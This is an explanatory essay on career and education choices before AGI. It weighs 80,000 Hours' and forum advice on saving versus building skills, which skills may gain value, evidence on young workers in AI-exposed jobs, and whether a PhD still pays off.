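# Careers, skills and degrees before AGI: the advice of 80,000 Hours and the forums

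## Why might skills still pay if AI will eventually do most work?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically useful work at least as well as people. Estimates of when it will arrive, usually called timelines, range from a couple of years to several decades. This uncertainty makes choosing a career harder, because a degree or a long apprenticeship takes years and money up front and pays back slowly. If AI takes over the work before the training has paid for itself, the person might have done better to take the best-paid job on offer and invest the wages.

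The charity 80,000 Hours and users of two forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, have argued about this at length. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in an average career, publishes advice on careers that do good. Benjamin Todd co-founded it and wrote its main articles on AI and jobs. The Effective Altruism Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. LessWrong is an older, related forum about reasoning and AI.

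Economists use the term human capital for the skills, knowledge and credentials that raise what a person can earn or achieve by working. Financial capital is savings and investments, which can produce income whether or not their owner works. 80,000 Hours prefers a wider term, career capital, for anything that puts a person in a better position later, including skills, contacts, credentials, reputation and savings.

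The advice also serves two aims, a person's own income and their effect on the world, which can favour different careers. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host told Todd that the charity steers people towards AI safety research and engineering, which look likely to be automated early, while nursing and the skilled trades look safer. Todd replied that somebody who cares about impact mostly cares about the transition to AGI, so it hardly matters whether the job still exists in forty years. He doubted that it matters much for income either, since he expects a society that gets through AGI to be 100 or 1,000 times richer. The host objected that somebody would have to deal with inequality first. Todd thought ordinary people would end up worse off than now only if inequality grew enormously and there was no redistribution at all. People who put money first tend to be less sure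 that ordinary people would be fine.

### The case for money, and the replies

Owners of buildings, machines and software pay wages because those things produce little without people, and AI reduces that need for people. A firm that wants more legal research or more code can rent computing power instead of hiring, so capital substitutes for labour in more and more of the economy. Money also becomes easier to turn into results. Rich backers today struggle to recognise talented people and win them over, and there is only one of each gifted engineer, but a program as good as that engineer can run on as many chips as a buyer can afford. People who have only their labour to sell therefore lose bargaining power, while those who already own capital keep their lead.

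*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one way AI could sharply reduce pay. If AI workers multiply much faster than railways, factories and other physical capital, each additional worker, human or artificial, has less equipment to work with and adds less to output, so wages fall.

*How to make money off of AGI ethically* (2023) is a LessWrong dialogue between Will Eden, Zvi Mowshowitz and Noah Kreutter, who all have backgrounds in finance. Kreutter guessed that career capital is most readers' most important asset, and said that people on the margin of attending graduate school "should definitely avoid it". If an asset will lose its value early, its owner should use it early, so he would pick quantitative trading over consulting and bring earnings forward as far as possible. Eden agreed that once machines exceed people at every skill, even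 the best programmers are unlikely to earn much, though he thought people who work directly on improving AI could command a premium for many years.

Someone can accept the whole argument about capital and still not recommend saving. One essay that circulated on both forums makes that argument at length, but its writer has since said that it is not a defence of saving up for life after AGI. The writer would be sad if a reader took a quantitative-finance job because of it, thinks the years before AGI are an unusually good time for ambitious work, and would tell a bystander to put social connections ahead of money.

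Part of the reply to the case for money is that most people have very little of it. Someone with $20,000 in the bank and a $50,000 salary will earn more than twelve times their savings over the next five years, so a modest change in earning power matters more than how cleverly they invest. Mowshowitz made the point more broadly in the dialogue, saying he would rather be rich in reputation, connections, family and skills than in his portfolio. But he added that he would not plan on a tenure track or anything else that takes many years to produce benefits.

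Savings may also matter less than savers hope. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), a LessWrong post, opens with the advice to take the family trip to Italy now. It argues that if AGI goes well, abundance will make any given sum matter less, and if it goes badly, the saver may be dead, so people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050. A commenter answered that goods will get cheaper, that AI shares may keep rising after their owners lose their jobs, and that countries without large AI companies to tax may offer little public support. The post's writer conceded the value of an emergency fund but doubted that most readers have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives. The commenter seems right about the middling outcomes, in which people survive, machines do the work and governments share little of the proceeds.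 Even a modest chance of those outcomes is a good reason to save something.

Todd favors doing both. He published an essay in December 2024 on how an ordinary person can prepare for AGI, and went through the advice again in *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Someone who spends everything in expectation of AGI will have no pension if they are wrong, while spending 20% more each year for five years buys perhaps an extra holiday. Todd cited Merton's portfolio problem, a standard model of how much to consume and how much to invest. Even with a sizeable allowance for the chance that money stops being useful, he said, the best choice under the model is to spend only a percent or two more than otherwise. He also expects the rush to build chips, factories and robots to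 make capital scarce and returns very high, and some things, such as land and perhaps life extension, to stay worth paying for.

On the same podcast he linked the two halves of the advice, saying that people should stay a step ahead of automation, earn well while that lasts, and save the money to live on if AI automates every skill. Todd's June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, *How not to lose your job to AI*, likewise tells readers to learn the skills that AI will make more valuable and to save more so that they depend less on government redistribution. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement* similarly argued that savings are worth more to somebody whose job is about to disappear, and that the ability to change direction quickly is probably worth more still.

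### How automation can raise wages

All of this depends on the claim that wages will rise before they fall, which many people find counterintuitive. Todd argues that when a machine does one task in a job more cheaply, the pay for doing that task by hand drops, but the rest of the job still needs a person, and each person now gets through more of it. For example, no firm would hire a marketer who costs $50,000 a year and brings in $30,000 of revenue, but if AI tools raise that revenue to $60,000, hiring makes sense.

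Whether total employment then grows depends on how much more of the product people want once it is cheap. Most people need their accounts done once a year and won't buy more accounting when the price falls, but many would take more luxury holidays if the price fell by nine tenths. In both cases the economy gets the same goods for less, and buyers spend the difference elsewhere, including on things that machines cannot yet produce. Those things become the bottlenecks, and pay for producing them rises. The process reverses for a job once machines do so much of it that selling more requires hardly any more people.

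Todd's favourite historical example is the bank teller. As cash machines spread in the 1990s, tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became much cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment kept rising until about 2008. Staff spent their time on customers rather than on counting notes. Then online banking let people bypass branches, and teller employment declined.

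With 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, banks need about 62% more branches to employ the same number of tellers. Banks expanded partly because branches became cheaper to run and partly because the law changed. American states had long restricted where banks could open branches, but many relaxed their rules in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1994 the Riegle-Neal Act opened the way to branching across state lines. Deregulation therefore probably explains part of the growth that Todd credits to cash machines, though we cannot tell how much from the number of tellers alone. The case still shows that a job need not shrink as soon as a machine takes over its most visible task, but it is weaker evidence that the machine caused the growth.

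Radiologists are a more recent example. People predicted for years that image recognition would put them out of work, but 80,000 Hours cited Todd in 2026 as saying that their employment is up and their average pay in the United States is something like $500,000. By his account, they spend only about a third of their time analysing images. They spend the rest working with colleagues and patients, dealing with broken machines and deciding whether to trust a scan. He estimated that AI had raised their productivity by 20% or 30%, which is roughly consistent with that division of time. A tool that halved reading time would free a sixth of the working day and raise output per hour by 20%, while one that removed the reading entirely would raise it by 50%. These are rough figures given in conversation. Employment may also have risen because demand for scans would have grown anyway, so the example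 shows that AI has not replaced radiologists, but not how much it has helped them.

Workers in other occupations have done less well. *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a later chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, gives the example of taxi driving, which ride-sharing apps made easier to enter. The number of drivers tripled and their wages fell by about 20%. The chapter also reports signs that software firms are hiring fewer of the most junior engineers while senior employment and average wages go up.

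### The tenfold rise and the crash

Todd uses an economic model to suggest that the human workforce as a whole could follow the same path as bank tellers. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how computing power and better algorithms improve AI, how that improvement leads to automated tasks, and how the economy grows when people invest part of the additional output in further AI. This feedback greatly speeds up growth in the model. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* gives growth rates during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60%.

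In the model run that 80,000 Hours describes, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them in the early 2030s. Average wages rise about tenfold until around 2037, then crash to zero. They peak some years after AI can do every task because putting it to work takes time. If 1% of tasks permanently remain for humans, wages keep rising instead of crashing, steeply at first, and everybody ends up working on that 1%.

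A simple example shows why automating 99% of tasks affects wages differently from automating 100%. Suppose a product requires 100 tasks, each taking one hour of human work. Once machines do 99 of them for next to nothing, a person can complete a product in one hour instead of 100, and wages rise because human labor is now the scarce input. If machines can do the last task too, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to run the machine. Todd compares partial automation to the change in farming, which once employed almost everyone and now employs a couple of percent of people in rich countries, where incomes are around 100 times higher.

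The user of the model chooses the 1% figure, however, so GATE cannot show whether any work will stay human. Laws might require a person, or customers might insist on one, but Todd himself notes that the more a human bottleneck limits output, the stronger the incentive to remove it. If AI judges were nearly free and were faster, more accurate and more impartial than human ones, a country might stop paying for human judges.

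Epoch AI presents the results as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own view of the future. The model leaves out advances in technology other than AI. It is least reliable close to full automation and beyond, which is when the wage crash happens. This is partly because training new AI has value in the model mainly as a way to automate more tasks, so spending on it drops to nothing once no tasks remain. The earlier rise in wages is also uncertain. In equally respectable economic models, wages can start falling well before the last task is automated, because automation outpaces the building of the capital that would keep the remaining workers productive. The tenfold figure is best read as proof that a boom before the fall is possible, and the date of 2037 deserves very little weight.

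Even a correct forecast of average pay would be a poor guide to what any particular worker will earn. *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, the notes to a podcast episode on the paper, points out that GATE has one representative agent making all the big decisions about saving and investment. Such a model can't show translators' fees collapsing while electricians' fees double. If ten workers start on equal pay, and nine see it halve while the tenth comes to earn twenty times as much as before, the average rises by 145%. Todd expects something milder in the short run, with fewer junior office staff and a larger class of managers overseeing AI agents, and he thinks unemployment of around 10% is quite likely because of the pace of change. Workers share in the boom only if they have a skill that is still needed alongside the machines, or learn one in time, so 80,000 Hours proposes four tests for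 such skills.

### When does training pay for itself?

A small calculation, with invented figures, shows what the decision turns on. Training costs $60,000, lost wages included, and adds $15,000 a year to income. Let r be the interest rate, h the yearly chance that the skill stops paying for good, and g the yearly growth of the premium while it lasts. A payment due t years from now is then worth 15,000 × e^(−(r+h−g)t) today, and adding up all such payments gives

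value = 15,000 / (r + h − g),

so long as r + h is larger than g. The interest rate is 5% in every row of the table.

| Chance per year that the skill stops paying (h) | Growth of the premium (g) | Premium begins | Value today | Gain or loss after the $60,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | at once | $100,000 | +$40,000 |
| 25% | 0% | at once | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| 25% | 10% | at once | $75,000 | +$15,000 |
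| 10% | 0% | after four years of study | about $55,000 | about −$5,000 |

If the premium does not grow and there is no delay, the training breaks even at h = 20%. This means the skill stops paying after five years on average, which is a fairly pessimistic assumption. If the premium grows, as Todd expects for skills that AI makes more useful, the training can break even at a higher h.

Having to finish a four-year course first cuts the break-even value of h from 20% to roughly 9%. At h = 10%, there is about a one-in-three chance that the skill will stop paying before the course ends, and the student will have spent the $60,000 regardless.

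A higher r strengthens the case for investing money instead of spending it on training. If the scramble to build AI pushes safe returns up to 15%, training with a 10% yearly risk and no growth is worth the $60,000 it costs, and at any higher return, investing the money is better. Todd's forecast of very high returns on capital therefore somewhat weakens his advice on skills, at least for people who already have $60,000 to invest. People who would have to borrow the money also face a higher r.

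A constant h is the least realistic part of the exercise. Todd argues that AI's share of a job could grow as much as eightfold a year, from 0.5% to 4% to 32% and then to nearly everything. In that case, a skill would pay reliably for a few years and then stop paying quite suddenly. With a fixed end date, a 5% interest rate and no growth, the premium would have to last about four and a half years to recover the $60,000.

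Impact has to be calculated separately from income, because skills don't add the same amount of influence each year. In the 2026 interview, Todd guessed that somebody who has spent ten years working up through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He weighed this against the view that the world would be least prepared for AGI if it came early, which makes work done soon unusually valuable. As a compromise, he suggested planning for a date somewhat later than the shortest timelines, with younger people in particular leaning towards the medium-length scenarios. A young person who wants to have an impact could reasonably accept a longer wait for skills to pay off than would make sense for income alone.

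## Which skills does 80,000 Hours expect to gain value, and does the evidence agree?

In his June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd asks whether a skill is hard for AI, whether companies need it to deploy AI, whether people would buy far more of what it produces, and whether others need a long time to learn it. He looks for skills that pass at least two of these tests and ideally all four.

Each test rests on a standard economic idea. If employers cannot easily substitute a machine for a person, cheap machines do not lower the person's pay. A skill needed to deploy AI is a complement to it, so demand for the skill grows as AI spreads. Whether people would buy more depends on the elasticity of demand, or how strongly purchases respond to price, which is high for luxury holidays and low for accounting. Learning time determines how quickly the supply of workers responds. When demand jumps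 and newcomers need years of training, employers bid up the pay of people who already have the skill.

Todd uses the jobs below to illustrate one or two tests each. The table fills in the others from his general argument.

| Job | Hard for AI | Needed to deploy AI | People would buy far more | Slow to learn | Pay Todd expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electrician | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the building boom lasts | Yes | Grows faster than the economy |
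| Server at an expensive restaurant | Yes | No | Yes | No | Keeps pace with the economy |
| Bespoke tailor | Yes | No | Perhaps, as a luxury | Yes | Keeps pace with the economy |
| Tax accountant | Only the complex cases | No | No | Yes | Uncertain, with routine work at risk |

The server and the tailor both pass two tests, yet Todd expects their pay to do no better than average, so the number of tests a skill passes is a poor guide to its future value. Being needed to deploy AI seems to matter most, because demand for such a skill grows with AI as well as with general wealth. If the skill also takes a long time to learn, newcomers can't quickly compete away the gain. Long training does little for the accountant, though, because clients still file only one tax return a year.

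Electricians are the best case, though the evidence is thin. 80,000 Hours points out that electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average. This figure doesn't show how much their pay has risen, and some of the gap may predate the data-centre boom.

### The skills Todd favours

The 2025 article recommends six groups of skills:

- using AI to solve real problems, which includes choosing what to work on, writing clear instructions, knowing where models are weak and checking their output
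- personal effectiveness, by which Todd means productivity, social skills and learning quickly
- leadership, including management, entrepreneurship, strategy and the judgement of a real expert
- communications and taste, especially where an audience trusts a particular person
- getting things done in government
- complex physical skills in unpredictable settings, such as surgery or wiring a data centre

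His top piece of advice is to learn to use AI on real problems, which most people can start doing in their current job.

He is less sure about coding, data science, applied maths and other technical work that applies existing knowledge, and about routine office work, visual creation and predictable manual jobs such as driving. Office work leaves plenty of examples for AI to learn from, and the research he cites finds the greatest exposure in American jobs paying roughly $100,000 to $200,000. He thinks spending a month or two learning to code may be worth more than it used to be, because AI speeds up the learning and lets people do more with a little knowledge, but spending years on it may be worth less.

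### Skipping the entry-level job

People used to learn leadership by starting in the routine jobs that Todd expects AI to make scarcer. He advises new graduates to look for ways to skip them. Small, growing organisations divide work less finely than large companies, so junior employees get to run things sooner. Todd most favours start-ups that apply AI to a practical problem, because employees learn about AI and running a business at the same time.

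Someone who can't get such a job can practise on a small scale by managing a contractor, helping to launch a product, or running a side business or a community project. Failing that, he suggests sectors that depend on physical presence and social skills, such as mediation, events and luxury tourism.

The side projects are easy to try, and little is lost if AGI arrives early. It is less clear whether employers accept them in place of a first job. Running a blog shows initiative, but it gives an employer little reason to trust somebody with a team or a budget.

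### What the 2026 book changed

In his book, published in May 2026, Todd keeps the four tests and the minimum of two. He adds that a skill should be quick to learn relative to its value and useful in many jobs. In the web version of the chapter, 80,000 Hours warns readers not to train as lawyers, accountants, financial analysts, actuaries, writers, translators or graphic designers without thinking seriously about AI.

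The list of skills has changed too. Applied maths, uncertain in 2025, is now among the useful specialisms. Machine learning engineering is on the list even though AI is automating much of it, because the parts left to people are gaining value. 80,000 Hours now rates complex physical skills lower and expects the value of most of them only to keep pace with the economy, except for those used to build and maintain robots, data centres and factories.

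Other new entries, such as AI governance and expertise on China, strongly reflect the charity's views about which problems matter most, so their inclusion doesn't mean that these skills pay well.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours that month, Todd added that people should start from what a skill pays today and then adjust for the trend. A well-paid skill that is losing value can still pay more, for many years, than a badly paid one that is gaining value.

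### Long tasks

Todd considers some skills hard for AI because AI does the work badly, and others because people want or require a human however well AI does it. His claims about what AI does badly have gone out of date much faster than the others.

Todd based those claims on how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a grade and adjusts. This works well for maths and code, where a computer can check the answer at once, but badly for building a company, which takes years and has no correct answer to check against. Todd therefore expected AI to struggle longest with tasks that are long and messy (lacking clear instructions and measurable results). He wrote in June 2025 that even in software, AI could manage only tasks of about one hour.

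METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this limit with the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

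METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly forty times Todd's figure from 17 months earlier. The increase also came on the harder part of the scale. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

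A task's messiness has proved a better guide than its length to whether AI will struggle with it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the same update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Someone choosing a skill today should give little weight to how long the work takes and more to whether anyone can check the result quickly.

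### Research taste

Todd named research taste as one of the last things AI would learn. The term covers choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the experimental part, with the problem already chosen.

They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model or person under test only proposed experiments and drew conclusions. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill could not affect the comparison much. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours of elapsed time.

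Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments. Models were then compared with the best expert attempt, mainly on computing time. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

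Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, it took 14 months to double. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but the quality of their final results has improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

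The tasks suited AI in one respect, because a clear score showed whether an experiment had helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse on it too. The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment.

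None of the models' 540 submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is no evidence of a human advantage.

The 2026 book stresses choosing the problem, a part of taste that TasteVal leaves out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the work that human researchers in the same areas later did. The AI agents fell well short of the human communities, more because they failed to turn general directions into the concrete approaches that people pursued than because they missed the directions themselves. But this method counts a good idea as a miss if no human pursued it.

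Experts disagree about what good taste is. Anthropic built a test from safety researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lack of a clear standard makes taste harder to train into AI, and hard for a young researcher to prove to an employer.

Todd's argument about bottlenecks also applies here. In the May interview with 80,000 Hours, several months before TasteVal appeared, he said that the human part of AI research would keep gaining value until "you're basically at full AGI". He also said that software engineers already feel busier than before, because each manages something like ten AI agents and nobody can review the code fast enough.

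The argument is sound, but it concerns only the value of the remaining work, not the number of people who will do it. Suppose ten researchers spend half their time designing experiments and half deciding which questions deserve them. If AI takes over the design, the team can handle twice as many questions. A laboratory that wants twice as much research keeps all ten, and each becomes more valuable, but one that can't afford the chips for more experiments may need only five. Todd warned in 2025 that the standard for true expertise would keep rising, and that people should pursue it only if they could reach the front of a field quickly and stay there. TasteVal makes that warning more important for people whose expertise is mainly in running good experiments.

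### Work that people want a person to do

Todd's 2025 article lists several job protections that better AI models do not remove, including legal liability, professional lobbies, the need for someone on site and a preference for human contact. For example, a better model does not change who is legally responsible for a bridge or whether parents want a human nanny. The article also lists the need to check AI's strange mistakes and the slowness of large institutions, but these protect a job only until the mistakes become rare or the institutions adapt.

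In the interview, Todd used economist Alex Imas's term "relational jobs" for work that customers value partly because a human does it. Examples include luxury services, crafts and some art, and people tend to spend more on them as they get richer. Todd suggested working on the bottlenecks of the AI economy while that work is rising in value, and moving to a relational job later.

Even when people prefer a human, that preference can fail to support many jobs. Todd notes that most couples would like live musicians at their wedding, but most play a recording because it costs much less. He has also met many people who use a chatbot as their main source of talk therapy, although they would value a relationship with a human therapist. Some relational work is also easy to enter. If large numbers of former office workers apply to be restaurant servers, the fourth test implies that pay will fall,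 however much diners like being served by a person.

For someone who cares more about impact than income, government is probably the most important case. Todd expects citizens to want humans making public decisions, so knowing how to get a policy passed should remain useful even if AI does most of the analysis.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence on entry-level work comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with less exposed ones. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after adjusting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

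The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026. Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs, mostly because firms have hired fewer of them rather than dismissed more. The losses are largest where AI mainly replaces human tasks. Where AI mainly assists people, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. There is no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

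This fits Todd's picture of top-heavy firms quite well. It gives less support to his forecast about pay, because firms have adjusted the number of jobs rather than base salaries.

The cause of this pattern is less certain. Todd thought in 2025 that higher interest rates explained most of the weakness in the market for software engineers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that the gap remains when they control for interest rates and remote work, or exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

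In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, either against earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. They did find some link between unemployment and occupations that allow remote work, which could point to a cause other than AI.

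Both findings can be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's results are evidence against a general crisis for graduates, but much weaker evidence on whether entry-level jobs in particular careers are disappearing.

Danish records come closer to isolating AI's effect because they show which firms adopted it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared each firm's employment with its existing trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms that had not adopted it. The adopters, too, cut hiring and left wages unchanged, and the shortfall was 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others. Adoption explained only about a quarter of the jobs lost in exposed industries,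 which is a good reason not to attribute the whole American gap to AI.

The entire Danish effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Todd advises young people to join small organisations that use AI, and in Denmark those are the employers that have cut back on hiring. However, he specifies growing organisations, and the Danish average includes many firms that are not growing. It would therefore make sense for anyone following his advice to check that a firm is still hiring junior staff, since a small firm that is enthusiastic about AI may not be.

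## Is a PhD still worth starting?

When firms hire fewer junior staff, staying at university becomes more tempting. But a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, so someone who starts in autumn 2027 could finish after AGI has arrived. The forums have mostly debated whether to start one in terms of impact, particularly for people who want to do AI safety research.

### Six years against the forecast

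Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that people should think less about forecasts and more about personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to do in a path compared with their alternatives. He suspected that fit matters more for PhDs than for most choices because PhDs can be so hard, intellectually and emotionally.

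He took his numbers from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In March 2023 its median date for AGI was July 2027, but the forecasts were widely spread, with only a 7% chance of AGI arriving in 2027 and an 11% chance of it arriving after 2050. The forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it had already arrived under the question's definition. Excluding that 9% leaves a 41/91, or about 45%, chance that somebody who spent six years preparing would be ready in time. If the six years produce nothing useful and work after AGI is worthless, the delay preserves 45% of the career's expected value. A PhD would then be worth it if it multiplied later impact by more than about 2.2.

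This shortcut ignores the delay if AGI takes longer than six years, although the student loses six working years in that case too. It counts a whole career as lost if AGI comes sooner, although the student would have had only a few years of work to lose. The two errors cancel out if the chance of AGI is the same every year.

Lawsen thinks people give up less by doing a PhD than its length suggests, because it is closer to an entry-level research job than to six more years of school, apart from a year or two of classes in American programmes. He gives the example of Collin Burns, who was in the second year of his PhD when he wrote a paper that Lawsen counts as real research output. Some careers also require the degree, or nearly do. Someone who skips it enters a different career, rather than getting a six-year head start in the same one, and often spends the first couple of years there learning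 the basics. If a job doesn't require a PhD, Lawsen thinks starting one before trying to get the job looks much more like a mistake.

More recent forecasts make the case for starting a PhD look weaker. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd cited Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. This is not a forecast of AGI, but the date may be more relevant to future AI researchers than the date of AGI, because AI would be doing their job.

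Clark's forecast covers only about the next two and a half years, so extending it to six requires an assumption about the remaining 40% probability. The second row of the table assigns half of that 40% to a plateau lasting decades and the other half to automation within six years. The third row assumes that the yearly risk implied by Clark's figure, about 30%, continues. The last column assumes that the student's research is half as useful as the work they would otherwise have done.

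| Forecast | Career value left after six years | Required gain in later impact if the PhD produces nothing useful | Required gain if the PhD work is half as useful as a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, March 2023 | 45% | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Clark, then possibly a plateau | 20% | 5 times | 3 times |
| Clark, with the same yearly risk continuing | 12% | 8.3 times | 4.7 times |

The lower rows depend on one insider's forecast and a crude extension of it. Even so, the choice seems to depend on timelines more than Lawsen's title suggests. Good training could plausibly double what a researcher achieves, but a fivefold gain is a lot to expect. Timelines don't matter for a student whose doctoral research is as useful as any job they could get, because that student gives up nothing by doing the PhD.

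Tristan Cook made a similar objection in the comments. He agreed that personal fit matters and that nobody should plan around a median date. But estimates of the time left before AGI had fallen, so he thought the ideal number of people doing PhDs had probably fallen too, which means a higher bar for fit. He wanted advisers to say how their advice would change with the forecast, and guessed that the post would push slightly more people into PhDs. Lawsen replied that timelines change the value of the options much less than fit does. He also doubted that it makes sense to start by deciding what fraction of a community should do what. But Cook's point doesn't require a central plan, because each applicant can judge whether the gain they expect from a PhD meets the higher bar.

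### Is work worth more now than later?

Todd also objected that Lawsen's calculation gives a year of work the same value whenever it happens. He wrote in the comments that the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. Helping to build the community a year earlier brings forward all the growth that follows, so Todd valued that work 10–20% more for each year earlier it was done. He said this makes a year of work now worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work a decade later.

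Growth of 10% a year compounds to 2.6 times over ten years, and 20% to 6.2 times, so the top of his range, 10 times, is too high for the rates he gives. Reaching it would take about 26% a year, which might be a fair average for a field slowing down from 40% but is not the calculation he described. Over a six-year PhD, his rates give a premium of 1.8 to 3 times. Applying that premium to the whole delay would raise the required gain in the 2023 version of the calculation from 2.2 to between 3.9 and 6.6.

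Todd had two further reasons for urgency. Some research has to happen in order, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. And if the community has more influence when AGI comes early, it should put extra effort into preparing for that case. Someone who thinks short, medium and long timelines are equally likely might then want 70% of people to prepare for the short ones. Todd accepted that moving the median forecast from 25 years to 20 hardly affects the decision about a PhD. He thought the probability of AGI within ten years mattered more.

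Lawsen answered that he had also left out many considerations on the other side. Work after AGI probably has some value, especially under the definitions Metaculus uses. People working shortly before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. Experienced researchers may become more useful as a growing field fills up with juniors who need direction. He also pointed out that a PhD cuts off the most junior years of a career more than it delays the whole career by several years.

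This last reply considerably weakens the case for Todd's premium. If a trained researcher achieves five times as much in a year as a beginner, a beginner's year now, even at three times its normal value, is worth less than the trained researcher's year later. Todd conceded that he should have mentioned why work can become more valuable closer to AGI.

They also said that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, which favours starting. But someone who learns that timelines are short only when AGI arrives has no time to switch, whereas someone who learns that AGI is further off than they thought can still change plans. Lawsen took this as a reason to behave as if timelines are short, but wasn't sure which consideration was stronger. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post for junior AI safety researchers hoping to start in autumn 2025, recommends applying even if they are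 unsure, since applying takes fairly little effort and they can leave if something better turns up.

### Does a PhD make better researchers?

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the fullest case that the training is worth the time. The opinions are mainly those of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, an alignment research nonprofit. He recommends PhDs to people who want to be research leads, by which he means researchers who generate ideas, choose among them and decide how to respond to the results. He doesn't recommend them for most other jobs in AI safety. He thinks someone who wants to be very good at running experiments would learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

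He argues that a PhD gives students quick feedback on their research ideas. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often see at once how promising it is, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets feedback every week. Independent researchers usually have no such mentor. Engineers in companies may have one, but their managers often set the agenda, so they get little practice choosing problems. A PhD student can expect funding for three to five years, which is long enough to try two or more risky agendas.

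Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes around five years, and says the path looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. A ten-year timeline, he says, would still leave about five years to contribute. A commenter objected that AI arriving "within" ten years could come as soon as next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every scenario, and that if a PhD makes somebody's research three times better, half the time may be enough.

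Which of them is right depends on what "within ten years" means. The required gain is the working time available without a PhD divided by the time left with one, both averaged over the possible dates:

- If AGI arrives in exactly ten years, a five-year PhD uses up half the time, so the research has to be twice as good.
- If AGI is equally likely at any point in the next ten years and certain by the end, the PhD leaves only a quarter of the expected working time, so the research has to be four times as good.
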